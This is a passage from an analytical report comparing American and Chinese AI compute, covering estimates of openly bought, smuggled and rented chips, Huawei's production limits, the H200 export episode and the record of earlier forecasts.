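The 14 to 1 ratio is the best of the three for judging how much compute each country's companies have bought openly, and therefore how well the export controls have limited legal sales. The 7 to 1 ratio is better for assessing a crisis in which Chinese companies lose access to data centres abroad, because they would still have the chips inside China.

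The 5 to 1 ratio isn't a good measure of either country's total compute. The cluster list is more useful for learning about individual sites, such as how many chips a developer has in one place. None of the three covers accessible compute, which includes rented chips in other countries.

### Is China's official total plausible?

The Chinese government's own figure for the country's AI compute was reportedly about 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 and 1,882 exaflops more recently. An exaflop is a quintillion operations per second. The total means little unless we know how many bits long the numbers in those operations are, so the table converts the end-of-2025 figure under three assumptions about that length.

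| If the figure refers to | Speed of one H100 | China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1,979 trillion per second | 0.8 million H100e |
| 16-bit operations | 989 trillion per second | 1.6 million H100e |
| 32-bit operations | 67 trillion per second | 24 million H100e |

The figure can't refer to 32-bit operations, since that would give China more AI compute than the world had bought. It could refer to 8-bit operations, but the total would be a little low, because Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had openly bought about 1 million H100e by then. It most likely refers to 16-bit operations, which would mean China had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. On the same basis, 1,882 exaflops is about 1.9 million H100e.

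Independent estimates are in the same region:

| Estimate | H100e | Includes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | about 1 million | chips that Chinese companies bought openly |
| Epoch AI, with its median for smuggling | about 1.7 million | the same, plus smuggled chips |
| Chinese government, if 16-bit | about 1.6 million | presumably chips inside China |
| ChinaTalk | about 2.8 million | smuggled chips and chips used remotely abroad |

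ChinaTalk reached its estimate of 2.8 million by two separate methods. One writer added up the chips China could have bought, smuggled, made or rented, and another worked out how many it would need to train and serve its models. They compared results only after finishing. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

The Chinese government's figure of 1.6 million H100e is 8% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, or 10% of the 16 million in operation. Both are close to the 10% that Epoch AI gets from customs records. This is some evidence that the official figure is roughly accurate, although it could still include idle chips or count some twice. The American government publishes no equivalent total, so there is no official ratio to compare with Epoch AI's.

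Some press coverage has claimed that China's compute turned out to be "6,000 times" earlier estimates, which can't be right. The earlier estimate would have been 265 petaflops (1,590 exaflops divided by 6,000), the speed of about 270 H100s, and DeepSeek used 2,000 chips to train a single model. Most likely, someone confused petaflops with exaflops, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Without that error, the official total would be six times the earlier estimate, which would not be surprising if the earlier estimate came from a list of known clusters.

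## How much could hidden and rented chips change the estimate?

The ratio of 14 to 1 counts only the chips that Chinese companies bought openly. It misses chips smuggled into China in breach of the export controls, and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Both are hard to count because the people who know the numbers have good reasons to keep them private.

### Estimating smuggling from both ends

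A smuggler has to get chips out of the legal supply chain, typically through a front company outside China, and then find a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled total twice, once from evidence about how chips leave the supply chain and once from evidence about how they sell.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists made public in 2024 and 2025. They range from a college student with six A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, to an alleged scheme involving about 80,000 chips, and together come to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it because much of the smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

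The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most, and there is very little evidence for it. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Its range is 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the top as 60%. It expects a higher rate than in some other illegal trades because investigators who catch repeat offenders can trace their earlier deals.

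Suppose 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e reached China. The smuggled total would be 520,000 if these were a quarter of all smuggled chips, 1.3 million if they were a tenth, and about 160,000 if they were four fifths. Epoch AI's diversion model gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about what share of smuggled chips is detected could account for most of the uncertainty.

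The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, though their reporters spoke to only 25 and 11 of them, respectively. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who bypass the dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

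Both intervals come from Monte Carlo simulations, the method of repeated random draws that Epoch AI also uses to estimate who owns the chips.

Epoch AI then averages the draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model, which has firmer evidence about specific cases. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is closer to the resale model's median, even though diversion gets more weight, because both models produce a few very high totals that pull the averages up.

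Averaging the two models also gives a narrower interval than either model gives alone. This is justified only if the models' errors are independent, but the models use some of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the smuggling that Epoch AI found alleged in public.

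The larger one concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that its employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that sent them on to China. *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the British security institute BISI, reports that the authorities arrested Supermicro's co-founder and two colleagues in March 2026. The three allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. Prosecutors specify that $510 million of the servers reached China, but also say that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

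The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, since 2023. Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000, or about 111,000 H100e, as possibly smuggled, but allows that perhaps none of them reached China.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, includes the ownership structure behind these imports in its analysis of how restricted chips reach China. However, *MegaSpeed*, a SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, identifies Alibaba as the company's main customer. If Alibaba rents some of the missing GPUs in a data centre that Nvidia didn't visit, they should be counted as rented chips, not smuggled ones. An analyst who adds the two categories could count them twice.

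### Do other estimates confirm it?

There are two other public estimates of smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk extended their estimate to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions to H100e.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
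| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's figure is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips, but 47% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e mainly because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch AI's assumption looks better, because the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell, was the most sought-after and widely available model on the Chinese grey market.

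The three intervals overlap a lot, but the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case, which also accounts for half of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's diversion model. The diversion model is the only one that doesn't start from CNAS, and its median of 530,000 is some reassurance that the others are not wildly wrong.

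The $3.2 billion gap described above between Chinese and Malaysian records of the same server trade is a better check because it doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. Juniewicz published the comparison in September 2026. If the gap consisted entirely of AI servers at about $17,700 per H100e, the price implied by the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. If the Chinese records include the smugglers' markup, which can be 50% to 100%, the total would be 90,000 to 120,000.

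It makes sense that smuggled servers would show up in Chinese records but not in Malaysian ones. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them. Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship them since 2025. In October 2026, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

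Legal trade could also explain part of the gap. For example, if a Malaysian factory sells servers to a dealer in Hong Kong who sends them on to Shanghai, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may not contain AI chips. Juniewicz claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling. The data also cover a single route, so they fit a total of 300,000 H100e about as well as 1.6 million.

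Legal paperwork doesn't guarantee where a chip ends up either. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack with all the required permits and an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

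### ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million

The total that ChinaTalk got by counting chips, which Aqib Zakaria published in April 2026, has four parts.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
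| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies, and nine smaller designers made the rest.

The rental figure comes from a list of data centres abroad that Chinese companies built or are known to use. Zakaria gave each one a range and then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The least certain item on the list is a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

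The interval for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were too high together or too low together. If their errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But the wider interval isn't unreasonable, because there may be sources of compute that nobody has thought of, and Zakaria doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out.

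At the median estimates, foreign chips provide about two thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies. They would still provide just over half if Chinese production were at the top of its range and everything else were at the bottom.

### Does the demand-side estimate agree?

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino reached the same 2.8 million from the work that Chinese chips have to do. ChinaTalk describes his calculation, which has three main steps:

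1. Corvino takes the 237,000 H100e that inference keeps busy and assumes that installed inference chips work 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
2. Training needs another 128,000. He started from the GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, raised them by half because he suspects that Chinese labs understate their compute, and guessed how many such runs other labs do each year. This brings the total to about 558,000.
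3. He assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The third step multiplies the estimate by five, based on a 20% figure that comes from conversations and other people's proposed range. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. His method is therefore consistent with almost any total inside Zakaria's interval, so the close agreement is mostly luck. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later summarised the two results as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than either method can support.

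The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. Companies presumably use rented chips most of the time, but if Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100e, they rent nearly twice the 558,000 that Corvino thinks they need for everything. Either he underestimated demand, Zakaria overestimated rentals, or a very large number of the chips inside China are idle. Corvino says he is least sure about surveillance and military uses, which leave few public traces, so an underestimate of demand is quite possible.

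### Who could count the rented chips?

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad until November 2026 because US controls covered chip shipments, not remote use, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. ByteDance, for instance, arranged to use 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, and Nvidia said this was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. That is about 83,000 H100e, or about 8% of the computing power Chinese companies had bought openly by the end of 2025.

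*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper limit on these rentals. Of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025, about 16 million remain after subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services. Subtracting the chips that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and correcting for Nvidia's smaller customers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent.

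Chinese companies can't be renting anything close to 9 million, since banks, start-ups and research groups all over the world use the same clouds. King adds up the reported deals and gets 670,000 H100e, which she treats as both the lower limit and the likely figure. The likely figure should be higher, because unreported deals can only add to the total. ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million includes an allowance for unreported deals and seems more plausible, although the size of the allowance is a guess.

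The cloud companies could count most of these chips, because they know who pays them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The Biden administration proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their customers in January 2024, but never put the proposal into effect.

The rule of November 2026 may produce better records. Exporters now have to check who owns a foreign data centre's customers and keep the evidence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if a data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies. But exporters will hold the records, which will contain little about customers who use less than the threshold of about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's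 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, presumably needs a lot of compute for such systems.

Rented chips may be less useful than chips a company owns. Still, Chinese companies seem able to use them for large training runs, since the heavy data traffic in a run stays inside the cluster, and Alibaba and ByteDance already seem to train their leading models abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way, because of the delay in sending data to distant data centres. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out.

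Nvidia won't repair smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

### How far does the ratio move?

The ratio of 14 to 1 compares 14.2 million H100e for the five American hyperscalers with 1 million for Chinese companies. The table adds smuggled chips to China's total and leaves everything else unchanged. The last column also adds ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented chips, 1.03 million H100e.

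| Smuggled H100e | China's total without rentals | Ratio | Ratio with rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million | 14 to 1 | 7.0 to 1 |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.29 million | 11 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.66 million | 8.6 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.6 million | 5.5 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

Some of the rented chips belong to the American hyperscalers, so they appear on both sides of the last column. If the hyperscalers owned all of them, and we moved them from the American total to the Chinese one, the median ratio would fall from 5.3 to 4.9. With smuggling and rentals both at the top of their intervals, the ratio would be about 2.8 to 1. Adding the smaller Chinese chip designers would lower the ratio slightly, and adding American companies outside the top five, such as xAI and CoreWeave, would raise it by more.

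The United States therefore leads across the whole range, probably by at least 3 to 1. If smuggling is at the median estimate, the two countries would have equal compute only if Chinese companies rented more than 6 million H100e from the hyperscalers. That is about 70% of the compute King thinks is available to rent worldwide, and nine times the reported rentals.

The size of the lead is much less certain. The ratio of 14 to 1 greatly overstates the gap in what each side's companies can use, which is more likely to be between 4 and 7 to 1. It is also unclear how well the export controls have worked. Smuggled chips would make up 22% of the compute that Chinese companies own at the low end of the smuggling interval and 62% at the high end, in which case the controls would mostly have changed how China gets its chips.

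These intervals don't apply to the 7-to-1 estimate by location, because the customs records behind it already include some smuggled servers. Adding all 660,000 H100e would count those servers twice.

The new American rule could also undo the effect of rentals. Data centres abroad that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence or face limits on future chip supplies. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips as a result, the median ratio would rise from about 5 to 1 back to almost 9 to 1, even though they would still own the same chips.

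## Will the lead grow or shrink, and can that be forecast?

Recent purchases make up most of the stock of AI chips, so forecasting the American lead means forecasting how many chips Chinese companies will make, import, smuggle and rent, and how many chips American companies will buy.

### How new chips change the lead

A country's lead in its stock of chips moves towards the ratio of the two countries' yearly purchases, so it can grow as well as shrink. Suppose country A has 80 chips and country B has 10, a lead of 8 to 1. In the first year A buys 120 chips and B buys 5, a ratio of 24 to 1, and both countries' purchases then grow by a factor of 2.5 each year.

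| | A's stock | B's stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 10 | 8.0 to 1 |
| After one year | 200 | 15 | 13.3 to 1 |
| After two years | 500 | 27.5 | 18.2 to 1 |
| After three years | 1,250 | 58.75 | 21.3 to 1 |

The lead climbs towards 24 to 1 but never passes it. Each year's ratio is an average of the previous year's ratio and the ratio of that year's purchases, weighted by the shares of old and new chips in B's stock. After one year, two thirds of B's chips are old, so the ratio is ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 24, or 13.3.

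### How many chips will Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, totaling 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% using the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favorable to Huawei.

Epoch AI based the estimate on the supply of memory, since each Ascend chip needs a particular kind. The last column uses the H100e values given earlier for each chip and adds up to roughly Epoch AI's total.

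| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. This scenario leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026, because Huawei's published plans to 2029 don't include more of them. But Huawei could change its plans if HBM stays scarce, so the 1% is closer to a low estimate than to the most likely outcome.

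Huawei and Nvidia are also imperfect stand-ins for their countries. Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestically produced AI compute. Nvidia's share of the American total is smaller than it looks, because Google and Amazon have their own chips. The Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had more than twice the computing power of Huawei's output for the whole year.

### Memory, transistors and packaging

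High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for roughly 1.6 million chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to replace the foreign supply. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei has to share that output with other Chinese chip designers.

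Epoch AI splits the gap in total computing power between Nvidia and Huawei, assuming Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, for a nearly 200-fold gap. In 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much HBM, but its chips should do 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100-fold. So even a very fast expansion of Chinese HBM supply only halves the gap, because Nvidia's chips keep improving.

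**Transistor density** limits how much arithmetic fits on a given area of silicon. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Feynman, the Nvidia generation after Rubin, should stack two layers of even denser circuits in 2028. Epoch AI expects that to raise the density ratio from about two to nearly four.

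Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Better transistors will increase density by only about 20%, so Huawei needs a further gain of more than threefold from other sources, mainly larger pieces of silicon or more of them in each package. A package joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into one chip.

Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre pieces work, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre pieces would, because they have 5.8 times the area and 0.7^5.8 is about 0.12. Huawei can join several small pieces instead, but a mistake in joining them wastes all the good silicon and memory in the package. Huawei probably shrank the silicon in the 950 for this reason, which would explain why its 2026 flagship has a lower peak speed than the 910C of 2025.

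### What would overturn the forecast?

Smuggled memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and Huawei would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

More Chinese memory could start to shrink the American lead by 2030. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, enough for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That is about a seventh of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. By then the American lead in total compute might be 15 or 20 to 1, so annual additions at 7 to 1 would reduce it. But this assumes that Nvidia's output stops growing after 2028, which seems unlikely.

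Several other assumptions are open to doubt. Huawei might regain access to foreign factories, as it did in 2024 when it bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. New kinds of AI models might need less memory bandwidth, so slower memory would be enough, although Nvidia would benefit too. The comparison also uses peak arithmetic speed. If it used memory bandwidth instead, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

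None of these changes brings Huawei near Nvidia before 2030. China could gain more compute, and much sooner, by buying American chips.

### What happened to the H200s?

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued against the decision. He estimated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He claimed that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

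Epoch AI's later figures support McGuire's comparison. Three million H200s equal 3 million H100e, which is more than three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 and about three times what it expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028.

The exports mostly did not happen. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions of the American rule of January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, China could receive at most half as many as American customers, and chips that passed through the United States faced a 25% tariff.

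Companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Commerce Department approved 879,000 of them, about a quarter. Together, those chips would have had about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had clearance by May but had received no chips. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

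By then the main obstacle was Chinese government policy. Officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, so those chips would add to the compute that China owns but not to the compute located there.

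In early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang's return a few days later did not restart the shipments.

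The published figures don't fit together well. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. That would buy 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly the average price of an H100, but the 600,000 chips cited by two unnamed people would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold to China, or the two people may be wrong.

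If "several" companies means between three and ten, 30,000 to 100,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the policy by November 2026, plus a small number through intermediaries.

Beijing's refusal also counts against McGuire's judgement that China's earlier rejection of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Washington then offered a much better chip, and Beijing still kept most units out, so it probably does want to reduce its dependence on American suppliers, even if that means having less compute.

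Chinese companies have looked for other ways to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to be allowed under the export rules. McGuire says the H200 has nine times the permitted processing power. If the same limit applies to these cards, the whole order would add at most about 330,000 H100e.

### How many chips would keep the lead steady?

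At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers owned 8.6 times as much compute as Chinese companies (14.2 million H100e against 1.66 million), including the median estimate for smuggling. If the world's compute grows 2.6 times in 2026 and the hyperscalers keep their share, they will add about 23 million H100e. The ratio would stay the same if Chinese companies added about 2.7 million.

The table compares the hyperscalers' additions with three amounts that China might have added. It scales up Huawei's output to account for other Chinese designers and leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

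| What Chinese companies add in 2026 | H100e | Ratio of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 1.1 million | 21 to 1 |
| The same, plus the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong | 1.7 million | 13 to 1 |
| Chips made in China, plus all 3.4 million that companies asked to import | 4.5 million | 5 to 1 |

Only the case in the last row would have narrowed the lead. Without large legal imports, Chinese companies would have needed about 1.6 million smuggled H100e in 2026, more than twice the median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined. The American lead in owned compute therefore probably grew in 2026.

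Chips rented overseas could have helped Chinese firms narrow the American lead in 2027. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that, before the new American rule on foreign data centres, the Institute for Progress projected that the overseas compute available to Chinese firms would grow from 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million is about twice Huawei's output for 2026. Alibaba's chief executive has since warned that the company may scale back its data-centre plans, and two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia.

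The Commerce Department can grant licences under the rule, so it could still allow much of this growth. Congress could also tighten the controls further. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Congress may add the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to report their location, to a defence bill it expects to pass in December.

### The case for a narrowing lead

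**Electricity** is China's clearest advantage. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11% when measured by the power its chips draw, but only 5% in H100e. China's chips therefore need roughly two and a half times as much electricity as everyone else's to do the same amount of computation. A country with plentiful power can run such chips, but it still has to obtain them.

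Europe 2031 projects that China's share will rise to about 15% by 2031, again measured in power. It is one of the few published forecasts of a narrowing lead. But a country can raise its share of power use just by installing less efficient chips, so part of the projected rise may not be a rise in compute.

In the same forecast, the world's AI data centres grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with a little under 70% of the total in the United States. American data centres would then need around 250 gigawatts, eight times the world total at the start of 2026. If the United States can't supply that much power, American companies might build more data centres abroad. China would then gain on the United States in located compute but not necessarily in owned compute.

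Chips look like the tighter limit in the nearer term. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because there are too few of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Slower American growth would give China more time to expand its production.

**Larger linked systems** could get more out of weak chips. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 linked Ascend chips in late 2026 and one of 15,488 in 2027. These systems may suit models that divide their work among many specialised parts, called experts, because spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip less to do.

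Huawei says each chip in the 8,192-chip system can send about 1 terabyte per second, but that is only the rate at which data enters the network. Data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how congested they get. The systems also use scarce chips, and McGuire calculated that Huawei could make only about 600 of the systems by 2027, even on his high assumptions. Huawei's existing CloudMatrix costs about $8 million, too much for smaller Chinese developers.

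**Chip-making after 2030** is harder to predict. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which it calls LogicFolding, and hopes to match the density of a far more advanced process by 2031. Much of the equipment for joining two layers is outside the American controls, and China has long experience in packaging. Huawei will try the method on phone chips first, since small pieces of silicon are less likely to have defects. If 70% of small pieces work, about half of stacked pairs will work, compared with about 1% of pairs made from 800-square-millimetre pieces. The first Ascend chip to use the technique should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman.

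A war over **Taiwan**, or a blockade of it, is the greatest danger to the American lead, because TSMC makes the leading American chips there. Either could stop most of the supply of new American chips while China's SMIC kept working. China would suffer as well. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The estimate covers semiconductors in general, so it doesn't show which country would lose more AI compute.

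For AI chips alone, the United States probably has more to lose, since it buys far more of them from Taiwan. But its existing stock would protect it for some time. If American companies bought no more chips and China kept adding 1.1 million H100e a year, Chinese companies would need more than a decade to match what the hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025, assuming the American chips lasted that long.

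### How have earlier forecasts done?

In *Why America Wins* (2025), the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It expected both shares to stay roughly the same through 2027. The American part of the forecast looks accurate so far, as Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States.

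China's share at the end of 2025 was just over 5% counting only openly bought chips, but about 14% by ChinaTalk's total, which includes smuggled and rented ones. The forecast allowed for smuggling but didn't explain how it treated rented chips, so it is hard to say whether it was right.

The AI Futures Project also imagined that China would begin to pool its compute in a single national project in 2026, while American compute stayed scattered. There is little sign of this. An analyst at Maybank told The Straits Times that he expects Chinese companies to fight over scarce chips at home, and that start-ups such as Moonshot AI may have to rent from their rivals. American compute is also more concentrated than the project forecast. It expected the leading American company to hold 15–20% of the world's compute in 2026 and 2027, but Google already owned about a quarter at the end of 2025.

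Blablová and Rahman predicted in July 2025 that China would not leap ahead within a few years and would stay at least one generation behind. This has held so far, but some of the trends they described have reversed. They found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about ten times in 2018 to three times, but the B300 is now 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 8 bits. They also thought that Chinese chips might match Western memory bandwidth within a generation, although they warned that controls on HBM could prevent it. Nvidia's new Rubin has more than five times the bandwidth of the 950DT.

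Forecasters have been less accurate about Huawei's production. Blablová and Rahman cited a target of 400,000 chips for 2025, and McGuire used the same number as his median case. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, which was McGuire's aggressive upper case. This twofold error hardly affects the comparison with Nvidia because Huawei's share was so small.

Government decisions have caused much larger forecasting errors. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing blocked most of them, and Nvidia stopped shipping. The scenario of 3 million H200s, if treated as a prediction for 2026, would have been too high by a factor of at least 30.

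## Does more compute produce better AI, and by how much?

Published estimates of the American lead in AI compute range from 5:1 to 14:1, while China's best models trail America's by four to eight months on most tests. By the simplest calculation, that compute lead should put American models well over a year ahead. Either compute matters less than the chip counts suggest, or Chinese developers have some way to make up for having less of it.

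### From chips to a trained model

The computing power behind a model is the product of six quantities:

*effective training compute = national stock × one developer's share × the part of that share spent on research and training × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency*

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation. A better training method produces the same model with fewer operations, which has the same effect as owning more chips. Because the terms multiply, a country with a seventh of the chips is at a sevenfold disadvantage only if the other five terms are equal.

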